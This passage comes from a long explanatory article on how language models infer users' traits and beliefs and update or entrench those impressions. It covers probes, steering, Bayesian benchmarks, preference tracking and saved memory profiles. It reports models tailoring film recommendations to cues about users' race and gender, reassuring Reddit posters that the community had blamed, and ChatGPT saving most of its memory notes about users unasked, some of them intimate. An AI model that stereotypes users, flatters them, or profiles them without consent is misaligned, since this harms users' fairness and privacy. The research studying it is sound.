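The recommendations changed significantly on at least one measure in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and group: 4 of the 9 groups for Qwen3 8B, 6 for Mistral and 7 for each of the other models. Chance alone would produce an average of at most four or five. Cues for white users had no significant effect in any model, and cues for adults had none in the three smaller models.

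Yan and colleagues then checked whether conversations that changed the activations more also changed the recommendations more. They measured the change in activations as

$$s=\frac{\lVert h_{\text{cue}}-h_{\text{neutral}}\rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{request alone}}\rVert}$$

and averaged it over the ten layers with the highest patching scores. Across the 50 conversations for each group, the correlation between $s$ and the change in recommendations reached 0.87, for Asian users in Llama. For Black users it was between 0.49 and 0.82 on plot summaries and between 0.72 and 0.85 on tagged films, depending on the model. For white users it never exceeded 0.34.

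The 0.87 is the highest of 80 correlations, but the results for Black users are too consistent to be explained by luck. Their meaning is less clear, because $s$ measures only how far the activations moved, not in which direction. Anything that makes one conversation more unusual than another could therefore increase both $s$ and the change in films. The low correlations for white users add little, because the films hardly changed for them. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a cue also introduces a topic, and that their design can't distinguish an impression of the user from a continuation of that topic.

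### Two cues at once

In another experiment, the conversations contained cues for two traits, such as race and gender. The combined cues changed the recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes each trait's cues caused alone.

Part of this shortfall may come from how the researchers measured it. Any rewording can replace a film or two, and adding the two separate changes counts that effect twice. If rewording moves the plot summaries by 0.06 and each trait moves them by a further 0.04, each trait alone gives 0.10 and both together give 0.14. That is 30% below the sum, even though the traits' effects add up exactly. The shortfall may also arise because a list of five films has little room for two themes.

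The activations were closer to additive. Yan and colleagues tried to reconstruct the change in activations caused by both sets of cues together as a weighted sum of the changes caused by each set alone. They measured the fit as 1 minus the size of the error relative to the size of the change. The fit averaged 0.65 using both changes and 0.44 using only the better one, so the models kept information related to both traits.

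The fit fell to about 0.10 when the researchers used the two separate changes from a different conversation with the same kinds of cue. If "Black" and "female" each had a single direction that explained most of the change, the changes from another conversation would have fit nearly as well. Most of a cue's effect on the activations therefore seems specific to the conversation, and an average direction for a trait captures only a small part of that effect.

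### Projection against an instruction to ignore the trait

To test whether the average directions affect the recommendations, Yan and colleagues removed them from the three smaller models while the models wrote their lists. They compared this with telling the model to ignore the trait. Their formula includes a strength $\alpha$:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(h\cdot v)\,v$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary projection, which sets the reading to zero. At $\alpha=5$, which produced many of the headline results, a reading of 2 becomes −8, so the intervention replaces the impression with a much stronger one of the opposite sign.

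The table shows how each intervention changed the share of films tagged for the trait, in percentage points, when the conversation contained cues for both race and gender. Negative numbers mean fewer such films. The third column uses whichever strength between 0.5 and 5 worked best.

| Model | Trait | Best strength | Strength 1 | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Race | −3.0 | −1.7 | +2.5 |
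| Llama 3 8B | Gender | +1.4 | +2.7 | −7.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Race | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Gender | −16.9 | −0.9 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Race | −9.2 | −1.9 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gender | −0.2 | −0.2 | +1.1 |

The most impressive result, a drop of 16.9 points for gender in Mistral, nearly disappears at strength 1. The drop is good evidence that the direction can influence the films, but poor evidence that it caused much of the original tailoring. The best evidence that a direction caused tailoring comes from conversations with cues for race and age, where removing Qwen's race direction at strength 1 reduced race-tagged films by about 6 points, while a random change of the same size didn't reduce them.

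The random change has to be as large as the change being tested. A random direction usually has almost no overlap with the activations, so projecting it out barely changes them. Yan and colleagues' original random control had this flaw, and they added a stricter one.

On plot summaries, projection at its best strength did at least as well as the instruction in 16 of 18 comparisons. But this measure counts any movement away from the recommendations for the target trait as a success, so even an edit that made the model choose films at random would score well. The comparison also favors projection because it uses the best of several projection strengths, chosen after seeing the results, but only one wording of the instruction.

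On tagged films, the instruction backfired in nine of the 18 comparisons, with increases of up to 5.3 points (for gender in Mistral). Some of these increases are small enough to be due to chance. In Llama, the instruction worked better than projection in four of six comparisons.

Projection significantly reduced films tagged for the target trait in 7 of the 18 comparisons. In three of those seven, films tagged for the other trait stayed about the same. In Qwen, removing the race direction from conversations with race and age cues reduced race-tagged films by 13 points and age-tagged films by 10.

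### What the user believes

An impression can also include the user's beliefs, such as whether they think honey goes bad. Kamdar (2025), in *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, studied impressions of this kind in Qwen3 8B. GPT-5-mini played users who believed, disbelieved or were unsure of 121 claims. The user revealed their view of a claim in the opening message, chatted about other subjects for three to six turns, and then asked a neutral question about the claim.

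At the end of that last message, a probe identified the user's belief 81.7% of the time for claims it hadn't trained on, compared with 57.9% for a text-only classifier. When Kamdar tested right after the opening message, the probe scored 93.1% and the text-only classifier 86.4%. The detour made the test much more informative because the belief was harder to infer from the wording.

Kamdar also tested where the information came from by blocking the last token's *attention* to the words that revealed the belief, then retraining the probe. Attention is the mechanism through which a model uses information from earlier tokens. The probe's accuracy fell to between 38% and 40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. A probe for whether the claim was true stayed above 80%, so the block hadn't simply disabled the model.

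This suggests that the model looks up the user's belief in the transcript when needed rather than carrying it from turn to turn. However, blocking attention removes many routes at once, and a record that is harder to read might survive. The experiment also tests only how the probe's reading arises, not whether it affects the answer.

Kamdar's attempts to answer the second question were inconclusive. Steering had no reliable effect on the tone or length of the answers. The direction from "doesn't believe" to "believes" was different for nearly every claim (the average similarity was about 0.15, where 1 means identical), so a single averaged direction was unlikely to work. Patching often produced nonsense because of a bug that Kamdar hadn't found.

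### Results that can mislead

A direction named after one trait usually encodes others too. When Holmov and colleagues steered one trait in Llama, 37% of the model's answers about the other twelve traits also changed. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) looked for individual units associated with race in three models. One of Llama's units for "Black" favors the words "Jamaica", "Caribbean" and "Jazz", and one for "Asian" favors Chinese surnames. Chen and colleagues dropped non-binary users from their data partly because classifiers trained on data that included them confused gender identity with sexual orientation. If steering "gender" changes an answer, a tester should therefore check whether the readings for age, income and nationality changed too.

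The effect of steering along a direction can also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that steering shifted answers about chakras one way in an empty context and the opposite way after a full conversation on the subject. Testers should therefore validate a direction on conversations of the same length as those it will be used on.

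Strong steering can disrupt the model's output before it changes the decision. In Llama 3.1 8B, Tripathy and Buckmann found that the combined probability of "approve" and "deny" fell below one half in the layers where steering had any effect. Their software forced a choice between the two, so it would have recorded a decision even though the model was more likely to output something else. At strength 5, Yan and colleagues' models still wrote proper lists of five films, and their scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points. But the lists shared only 39% to 59% of their films with the original lists, compared with 76% to 89% at strength 1. Testers should report the lowest steering strength that changes the answer and check that the text is still sensible at that strength.

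A failed intervention doesn't prove that the model's answer doesn't depend on the trait. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) points out that a model can hold two copies of the same information. If the probe learns to read one copy and the model uses the other, changing the first won't change the answer.

Robbani (2026) faces this problem in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, a study that gave Mistral 7B a survey respondent's identity and asked it to predict the person's opinions. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predicted opinions by less than 2% of their error. Patching had the clearest effect on combinations of race and political ideology, which the model represented less accurately than most others. Robbani changed one layer at a time, so copies in other layers could have hidden further effects.

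All of these tests need access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Most of the chat models in these experiments have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and much larger ones may represent their users differently. Results also vary by task. In Llama, the correlation between activations and tagged recommendations for female users was 0.66 for films, 0.17 for books and −0.10 for articles. A result about films is therefore weak evidence about medical or financial advice, where tailoring could do far more harm.

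## Measuring whether an early impression outlasts the evidence for it

A tester has to work out how far the evidence should have moved an impression before judging whether it is entrenched. If a model still takes Tomás for a woman after he mentions his beard, it may have had so much earlier evidence for that impression that one remark shouldn't overturn it.

### How far an impression should move

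Bayes' rule is easiest to use with *odds*, the probability of one answer divided by the probability of another. Each cue multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the cue is from one kind of user than from the other. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(z\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)}{P(z'\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)}=\log\frac{P(z)}{P(z')}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(c_i\mid z)}{P(c_i\mid z')}$$

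Here $z$ and $z'$ are two possible traits, such as "woman" and "man", and $c_1$ to $c_n$ are the cues. This form of the rule assumes that the cues are independent once the trait is known.

Suppose a model starts with even odds that a user, Tomás, is a woman, and he mentions three things that are each three times as common among women as among men. The odds rise to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. He then mentions trimming his beard, which we assume a man is 100 times as likely as a woman to write. The odds should fall to 27 to 100, or 21%. A model that applies only 0.3 of that last update on the logarithmic scale divides the odds by $100^{0.3}$, about 4, instead of by 100, so its probability falls only to 87%.

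The 0.3 is a useful measure in its own right:

$$k=\frac{\text{observed change in log-odds}}{\text{warranted change in log-odds}}$$

A $k$ of 1 matches Bayes' rule, and anything between 0 and 1 is too small an update. Testers should measure $k$ separately for evidence that supports the impression and evidence against it, because some models may update too little on all evidence. If the model's $k$ had been 0.3 for all four cues, its estimate would have been only 73% after the three hints and 40% after the beard. The 40% would still be wrong, but because the model updated too little on every cue, not because it favored its first impression.

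A tester can estimate the likelihood ratios by counting how many men and women mention their beards in real conversations, or can build an artificial setting, such as a game, in which the ratios are known. A tester can also give the model each cue alone in a fresh conversation and treat the resulting shift as the ratio. This last method tests whether the model is consistent, not whether its assumptions about men and women are true.

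An outright statement should get a larger ratio than a hint. If men write "I'm a man" in one chat in 100 and women in one in 100,000, the ratio is 1,000, and the statement would lower the 96% probability that the user is a woman to about 3%. Models seem to weigh claims partly by their source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that they follow false claims more often when the source appears more credible, and follow unsupported claims more often from the user than from a neutral third party. Those experiments concern claims on which the user has no special authority. There is rarely a better source on a user's gender than the user, so giving the user's word extra weight there would be correct.

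Some measurements make an impression look fixed when it isn't. A fall from 99.9% to 99% seems trivial but cuts the odds about tenfold, so testers should compare log-odds instead of percentages. Rounded answers can hide the change completely. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that once a model reports 100%, further supporting evidence cannot raise the figure, so testers cannot measure that evidence's influence.

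### Cues that repeat one another

The 27-to-1 odds depend on the three hints being independent. Suppose they are clothing design, a fabric shop and sewing patterns. Anyone who designs clothes is likely to mention the other two, so they add little about gender. For cues like these, each term in the sum has to take account of the cues before it:

$$\log\frac{P(c_i\mid z,\,c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})}{P(c_i\mid z',\,c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})}$$

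If male and female designers are equally likely to mention fabric shops and patterns, the probability that the user is a woman rises no higher than 75% (odds of 3 to 1), and the remark about the beard lowers it to 3%.

Either the model or the tester can mistakenly count such cues separately. A model that does so, and then updates correctly on the beard, will end at 21% instead of 3%. It will look entrenched, although its only fault was overconfidence before the beard was mentioned. A tester who makes the same mistake will set the standard at 21% and pass this model. Testers can distinguish overconfidence from a failure to update by measuring the model's estimate both just before and just after the contrary cue.

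### Swapping the order of the cues

The *order-swap test* doesn't require likelihood ratios, which are hard to estimate for real users. The tester gives the model the same cues in two orders and compares the final readings. A model that follows Bayes' rule should end at the same probability both times, even if the cues are correlated, because their order doesn't change their combined weight.

A model might give cues full weight until it forms an impression, then give any cue that contradicts that impression only 0.3 of its proper weight. If Tomás's three hints come first, the model ends with a probability of 87% for "woman". If the beard comes first, it discounts all three hints and ends at 3%. If the cues are independent, the correct probability is 21% in either order. A final reading that leans towards the earlier evidence, as here, indicates anchoring, also called *primacy*, while one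 that leans towards the later evidence indicates *recency*.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a model updates well. A model that weights every cue by 0.3 passes, and so does one that ignores them all. A simple swap can also miss a model that overweights both the first and the last cue, so the tester should put the contrary cue in the middle as well.

The cues must also mean the same thing in either position, which rules out "Actually, forget what I said". And if the user's traits can change, the order is itself evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone else took over the keyboard before the remark about the beard, and that this person is equally likely to be a man or a woman. The probability of "woman" just before the remark is then

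$$0.95\times0.964+0.05\times0.5=0.941$$

and the remark lowers it to 14% instead of 21%. A user's native language won't change during a chat, but a taste in food may change over a few months, and a model that favors recent evidence about food is doing the right thing.

The model's replies complicate the comparison because they will differ between the two orders and may themselves affect the reading. A tester can insert fixed, neutral replies to isolate the effect of the cues, then repeat the test with the model's own replies to see what happens in ordinary use.

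In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an order test on what users want rather than who they are. In one example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a launch failed. On writing, planning and coding tasks with this kind of ambiguity, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 42.8% of the time when the ambiguous request came first and 50.0% when the clarified version came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 45.7% and 55.4%.

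Lin and colleagues caution that order effects can overlap with a bias towards recent text. Such a bias alone should help when the clarification comes last, but success was lower in that order. A larger worry is that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the answers, including its own. It also checked the answers for traces of the abandoned interpretation, and scored these about twice as high in code (0.256) as in writing (0.125). A plausible reason is that a wrong assumption can shape a program's whole structure, while a wrong tone in a memo is easy to edit. An early impression of a user may likewise do more lasting damage in a study plan than in a list of films, but none of these studies tested that.

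### A stated identity against later stereotypes

For users' traits, the most detailed evidence comes from Neplenbroek and colleagues. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each conversation opens with an introduction that either states a trait ("Hi, I'm a woman") or reveals nothing. Over the next six rounds, the user mentions foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits and asks for advice. The researchers collected 404 such items associated with particular groups, mostly from social science articles. In 7,500 of the conversations, the items fit a different group from the one the user named. Other conversations used neutral items, such as bread or watching movies.

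The researchers measured the model's impression right after the introduction and again after one, three and six more rounds. They used probes, surprisal, a direct question ("What is my race?") and indirect questions, such as a request for a story about the user's favorite hobby. They kept the questions out of the conversation's history so that no measurement could affect a later one.

When the topics were neutral, the impression of the stated identity mostly persisted. After six rounds, Llama's probes still identified the stated group in over 90% of conversations for every trait. The accuracy of OLMo's probes fell to 67% for age and 44% for gender. Yet the stated gender had the lowest surprisal in 90% of OLMo's conversations, so the impression may have persisted even though the gender probe failed to detect it in longer conversations.

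Conflicting topics had much larger effects, but only for some groups. The table gives examples of how often the probes picked each group after six rounds, in percent.

| Model | Stated group | Later topics fit | Stated group, neutral topics | Stated group, conflicting topics | Stereotyped group, conflicting topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Man | Women | 99.8 | 55.8 | 41.4 |
| Gemma | Black | Hispanic people | 99.7 | 23.9 | 74.2 |
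| Gemma | Asian | White people | 99.8 | 98.6 | 1.4 |
| Gemma | Older adult | Teenagers | 100.0 | 89.5 | 6.5 |
| Llama | Woman | Men | 91.2 | 55.0 | 38.6 |

Llama's probes identified Black users correctly at least 99% of the time, regardless of what the users went on to discuss, so a model's impression can be stable for one trait but not for another.

These figures are shares of conversations and don't measure the model's confidence, so they can't be used directly in Bayes' rule, but the rule still gives a rough idea of what to expect. If "I'm a man" has a ratio of 1,000 and each of six hobbies is 1.2 times as common among women, the hobbies together shift the odds by a factor of only 3, and the model should remain more than 99% sure that the user is a man. If the model treats each hobby as three times as common among women and independent of the others, they shift the odds by a factor of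 729 and nearly cancel the effect of the statement. Gemma's readings would fit a model that exaggerates stereotypes or counts related hobbies separately, though the experiment tested neither explanation.

Here, later cues override an early statement, which is the opposite of anchoring. But the introduction always came first, so we can't tell whether the models favor recent evidence or give stereotypes too much weight wherever they appear. Running the same conversations with the introduction at the end would show which it is.

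The models' answers changed less than the probes' readings. After men discussed stereotypically female topics, Gemma's probe classified 41% of them as women, but only 9% of Gemma's answers to indirect questions mentioned women and no other gender. More often, Gemma left out what the user had told it. It correctly answered a Black user's question "What is my race?" 72% of the time after neutral topics and 18% of the time after stereotypically Hispanic ones. It never named the stereotyped group instead, so a tester who counted only wrong answers would have missed this effect.

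Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to restore the stated identity by adding the probe's weights to the activations in ten layers. Despite the conflicting topics, the stated group then had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations for every group, and in all conversations for many groups. The models also named the stated group more often in their answers. Part of this success may come from making the group's name a more likely word, since at high strengths Gemma's answer contained only that name.

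For users who had stated nothing, the researchers steered the model towards "no information" to cancel the effect of the stereotypes. Surprisal improved for some traits, but the answers to indirect questions generally mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before steering. One possible reason is that the probe had learned "no information" from opening lines such as "Hello, how are you?", so the resulting direction may represent the start of a conversation better than uncertainty about the user.

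### When someone else takes over

An informal experiment on Llama 3.2 3B tested how quickly a probe's reading of the user's age group changes when a different person takes over the conversation. Gemini 2.5 wrote 48 conversations, four for each ordered pair of different age groups. The first two messages came from a user in one age group and the next three from a user in another. When a user announced the change, as when a child wrote that his mother was taking over the computer, the probe's reading switched almost immediately. When nobody announced it, the switch took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group.

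This looks like the reverse of entrenchment, but it may be due more to the probe than to the model. The probe was trained on role-played conversations, and Garg found that the wording alone reveals the user's age in these. A single message about project deadlines might therefore make the probe output "adult" even while the child's messages still affect the model's answers. The experiment also had no standard for how fast the reading should change. After an announced change, the old evidence about age should count for almost nothing. If the change is unannounced, the right speed depends on how likely such a change was beforehand.

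The model's answers about the user didn't match the probe. When asked which of the four age groups the user belonged to, it overwhelmingly answered "child". In a second version, the model had to work a random code word for the user's age group into its answer, and it was accurate mainly for children. Steering towards the correct age group improved its performance on both tasks. The improvement with code words can't come merely from making a word such as "adult" more likely, so the direction seems to influence what the model reports about the user. A tester who relied on direct questions would have concluded that this model had a fixed impression of every user as a child, even though the probe's reading changed within a couple of turns.

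### Updates compared with exact probabilities

In artificial tasks, researchers can calculate exactly how far a model should update. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The simplest task showed the model 100 flips of a biased coin, one per turn, and asked for the next result. If every bias is equally likely at first, the right probability of heads after $n_h$ heads in $t$ flips is

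$$\frac{1+n_h}{2+t}$$

For example, 75 heads in 100 flips give a 74.5% chance of heads. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Part of the overshoot may come from the question, since a model that estimates a 75% chance of heads might put nearly all its probability on "heads" if it takes the task to be naming the likelier side.

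Another task comes closer to forming an impression of a user. The model received 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, along with each type's average rating for every film. It had to identify the type and predict the user's rating of one more film. The researchers measured the gap between the model's probabilities $p$ and the exact ones $q$ as

$$\tfrac12\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|$$

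which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. For the user's type, the gap shrank from 0.61 in the smallest Llama model to 0.45 in the largest. For the predicted rating, it *grew* from 0.28 to 0.53. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the exact calculation used every type's full range of ratings and not just the averages. Even so, a better impression of the user didn't bring the predictions closer to the exact ones, so a tester should measure updates in the impression and in the answers separately.

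When Samanta and colleagues gave the coin flips in a single prompt instead of one per turn, the smaller models' estimates changed visibly, while the larger models' changed less. A tester who pastes a whole conversation into one prompt may therefore get a different result from one who runs it turn by turn.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured whether updates weaken as an interaction goes on. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played games against opponents with hidden characteristics. In the simplest game, the opponent was one of two types, each of which chose between two moves with fixed probabilities. Probes read the model's belief $\hat b_t$ about the type after each round $t$. The researchers compared the observed update with the one that the opponent's move $a_t$ warranted:

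$$\hat\Delta_t=\log\frac{\hat b_t(z)}{\hat b_t(z')}-\log\frac{\hat b_{t-1}(z)}{\hat b_{t-1}(z')},\qquad \Lambda_t=\log\frac{\pi_z(a_t)}{\pi_{z'}(a_t)}$$

$\pi_z(a_t)$ is the probability that an opponent of type $z$ makes move $a_t$. Suppose one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%. Seeing A should double the odds of the first type, so a belief of 60% in that type should rise to 75%. If it rises only to 65%, the log odds have increased by 0.21 instead of the warranted 0.69, so the model has made about 0.3 of the warranted update.

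Sobotka and colleagues summarized many such pairs in two ways. The first, the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*, is the correlation between observed and warranted updates. It fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the simple games, and by turn 3 in a poker game and a word game. The second is the slope of the line through the same points, which measures the size of the observed updates relative to the warranted ones. For Llama in the simple games, the slope started near 1 and later fell below it. The slope is the better measure of entrenchment, because a model that made only 0.3 of every warranted update would have a slope of 0.3 but a perfect correlation. The slope is also less sensitive to a poor probe, since random errors in the probe's readings lower the correlation but don't by themselves flatten the line.

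Shrinking updates give early evidence more influence than late evidence, which is a form of anchoring. But the slope combines supporting and contrary evidence, so it doesn't show that the models were especially resistant to contrary evidence. The researchers also found that the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover from Llama's activations, and the middle moves were the hardest. This might lead a model to overweight both ends of a conversation, but information that is easier to recover doesn't necessarily have more influence. Chat users also differ from opponents in a game, notably because they can state who they are.

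### Forgotten and outdated preferences

A model can also give an early statement too little weight. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), simulated users stated a preference, such as a dislike of jazz, and later asked a question whose usual answer would violate it, such as what to do in New Orleans. Real conversations on unrelated subjects came in between. After ten turns, most of the models respected the preference less than 10% of the time.

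The models may still have had the information. On questions about restaurants, Gemini 1.5 Pro respected the preference 7% of the time, but 91% when the researchers added a sentence reminding it to consider what the user had said. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini, while o1-preview still scored 98% with it. These models are old, and current ones may do much better, but the method is still useful because if a general reminder restores the right answer, the model could still find the preference and had failed to apply it.

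Zhao and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user stated a preference and later stated the opposite one. The models followed the later preference more often than when the user had stated only one. Anchoring on the earlier preference would have made this less likely. The researchers suggest that repeated mentions of preferences draw the model's attention to them.

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on user preferences that changed over as many as 60 sessions. The model had to choose the best of four replies, and the wrong ones relied on outdated or irrelevant information. The best of the 15 models chose correctly 52% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On average, the models scored 62% when the reply had to describe how a preference had changed, but only 43% when it had to reflect the latest preference. This suggests that they often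 had the history available but didn't act on its last entry. We can't tell from the scores how often the models chose a reply based on an old preference, because outdated and irrelevant choices are counted together. A test of entrenchment would need to count the outdated ones separately.

An outdated answer doesn't prove that an early impression persisted. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a user prefers to learn visually, switches to reading, and later mentions that "visual" was an earlier choice and no longer applies. Moving that reminder closer to the final question, with the messages otherwise identical, raised Qwen2.5 7B's rate of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. The model was apparently repeating "visual" because it had just read the word. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers wherever the reminder appeared.

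Early assumptions can also persist because the model builds on them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes a simulated user who reveals a calorie problem to Llama 3.1 8B in six pieces. In its first reply, the model introduced four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. It then treated them as part of the problem, updating them as the real details arrived. It lost track of the request for a total and gave the calories for only one item. This example involves an assumption about a task, so it doesn't show that an assumption about the user's age or gender would persist in the same way.

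How strongly a model holds to its first answer also varies with the task. *DERELAB* (2026) measures this on logic problems in which new information changes the correct answer. GPT-5.1 kept its original answer in 43% of cases on problems involving rules with exceptions, but in only 5% on those involving properties passed down from a category to its members. Entrenchment measured on one kind of problem therefore may not hold for a model's impressions of its users.

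### Whether an impression can reinforce itself

A wrong impression might persist because it produces its own supporting evidence. If a model mistakes Tomás for a woman and suggests a skirt, that suggestion becomes part of the context for its next answer. Tomás may then ask about the skirt, which adds another apparently female cue. If he gets used to asking for help in a particular way, the same cues will recur in later chats. A saved profile could also preserve the impression directly.

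Under Bayes' rule, the model's own reply should have no effect. The model wrote the reply $r$ from the context alone, so once we know the context, the reply is equally likely whatever the user's real trait:

$$\log\frac{P(r\mid z,\text{context})}{P(r\mid z',\text{context})}=0$$

Tomás's response is new but weak evidence, because the model raised the subject. A man is much more likely to ask about a skirt after someone suggests one than to bring it up himself.

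Earlier experiments showed the first step of this process, that cues about the user change models' replies. There is only indirect evidence for the next step, in which those replies strengthen the impression. Samanta and colleagues had models judge 100 personal disputes posted on Reddit. In one condition, the model received the facts in order, with neutral acknowledgments in between. In the other, a simulated poster told the model the same facts in conversation, and the model replied. Conversation made the models less likely to blame the poster, especially early on, and the smaller models tended to keep this bias to the end. Llama 3B told one poster, whom the Reddit community had blamed, that they hadn't done anything wrong, and that reassurance stayed in the context.

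In a similar experiment on medical urgency, five of the seven models gave the correct urgency level a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower in conversation, even though the simulated patient described the symptoms accurately. But in both experiments the simulated user's wording changed along with the model's replies, so either could have caused the difference. Both experiments also measured the model's judgment of a case, not its impression of the user's traits.

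On the user's side, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analyzed about 140,000 ChatGPT sessions from 7,955 people in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*. Users kept bringing new tasks, but within about five sessions they had settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests. Those who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across the 13 expressions studied, later use was 6 to 49 times as common among people who had used the expression early.

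Polite people will write "please" both early and late, whatever happens in their first sessions. Zhu and colleagues tried to control for this with a regression that gave each user a separate baseline:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{u,k})=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\mathrm{Prime}_u+\beta_2\,k+b_u$$

Here $p_{u,k}$ is the probability that user $u$ uses the expression in session $k$, $\mathrm{Prime}_u$ records whether they used it early on, and $b_u$ is their baseline. $\mathrm{Prime}_u$ is fixed for each user, and the model assumes that it is unrelated to $b_u$. If polite people are more likely to write "please" from the start, $\beta_1$ will include the effect of their politeness. The researchers state that their data can't support causal claims.

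Habits matter for the Bayesian standard, whatever their cause. If someone writes "please" in 50 sessions out of habit, those aren't 50 independent cues, and a model that counts them separately will become far too certain of whatever it infers from politeness. The habits also aren't permanent, since the phrasing of 246 of the users became more varied again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The study didn't measure any model's impression of these people, or whether tailored replies had shaped their habits.

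The full loop therefore remains a conjecture. To test whether a model's replies reinforce its impression, a researcher could keep Tomás's messages fixed and vary only the replies between them, using some written for a woman, some for a man and some neutral. Any difference in the final reading would come from the replies, and under Bayes' rule there should be none. Testing whether tailored replies also change what people write next would require real users, because a fixed script, such as Neplenbroek and colleagues' templates, produces the same next message whatever the model replies.

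## What happens when the impression is saved as a profile

Within one conversation, a model can process the user's own words again before every answer. A saved profile carries an impression into later conversations without most of those words. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", which ChatGPT saved as "User likes Nirvana."

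ChatGPT made the guess last by extracting a statement from the request, saving it outside the conversation, and making it available to later conversations. The note leaves out the request and would also have left out anything that cast doubt on the guess, such as a mention that the music was for a friend's party. In a new chat, the note reads like something the user stated.

Saving an impression without its uncertainty makes it harder to correct, even for a model that updates perfectly. Suppose 85% of people who ask for bands like Nirvana do like Nirvana. If the user later remarks that grunge gives them a headache, which we assume is 50 times as likely from someone who doesn't like the band, the probability that they like Nirvana should fall to 10%. A model that treats the saved note as fact might start from 99.9%, and the same remark would lower its estimate only to 95%. Because that is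 the correct update from 99.9%, a test for entrenchment within that conversation would not detect a problem.

Errors also accumulate. A profile with ten such guesses, each independently 85% likely to be right, has about a 20% chance of containing no mistakes. One guess can also produce several notes. If Tomás's app has saved "she enjoys sewing", and later adds "interested in women's fashion" because the first note was in the context, the next conversation will contain two notes based on the same evidence, and a model may count that evidence twice.

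### What the main assistants save

As of late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry information between conversations. ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of notes written during chats. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has also drawn on past chats since April 2025, and a June 2026 redesign built the whole feature on a new version of that process. The new version combines information from many conversations and updates it over time, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes one about a past trip. This should reduce outdated notes, but it may make it harder to trace a note to the message it came from.

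ChatGPT users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may omit details, and the sources listed below an answer may not include everything that shaped it. An impression may therefore remain even if it doesn't appear in the summary.

Claude saves entries by topic during the chat, and users can read, edit or delete each one. The feature is on by default for individual accounts, but it leaves out subjects such as health, politics and gender identity unless the user opts in, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. This default should prevent an entry such as "User is a woman", but it wouldn't prevent "enjoys sewing and netball", from which a model could form the impression that the user is a woman in every new chat.

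In both products, deleting a conversation can leave the notes from it in place. Deleting the chat about Nirvana may therefore remove the only record of where the note came from.

Gemini can use past chats, the user's own instructions and, with permission, data from apps such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube (Google's *Personal Intelligence* lists them). Data from these apps often concern someone other than the user. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives the example of someone who buys heavy metal tickets for a brother's birthday and then gets concert suggestions. Other known problems include planning a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, and suggesting a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. Venkatachary doesn't report how often these problems occur. In November 2026, Google began rolling out a summary that lets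 users see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*). The rollout is officially for adults in the United States with a Google AI plan.

### What ChatGPT saved about its users

In a study presented at the ACM Web Conference 2026, Dash and colleagues analyzed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their data from OpenAI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They found 2,050 saved notes, from 1,058 conversations with 65 of these people. Yildirim (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You* that the data predate the redesign of June 2026. The data also cover only individual notes, not what the background process took from past chats.

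Users had asked for only 84 of the notes (4%). ChatGPT created the rest without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching users' messages for terms such as "remember", "save" and "forget". The terms they list are all English, but most participants lived in Europe, so the search may have missed some requests in other languages, though it would have to have missed a great many to change the conclusion.

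The researchers also had GPT-4o label the notes, and it found psychological information in 52% of them. Most of this information was less intimate than the term suggests. Nearly three quarters of the psychological notes recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, so "User likes Nirvana" would count. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological notes, or about 7% of all notes. Some of these were very personal, such as one about a user who felt lonely despite having friends and family.

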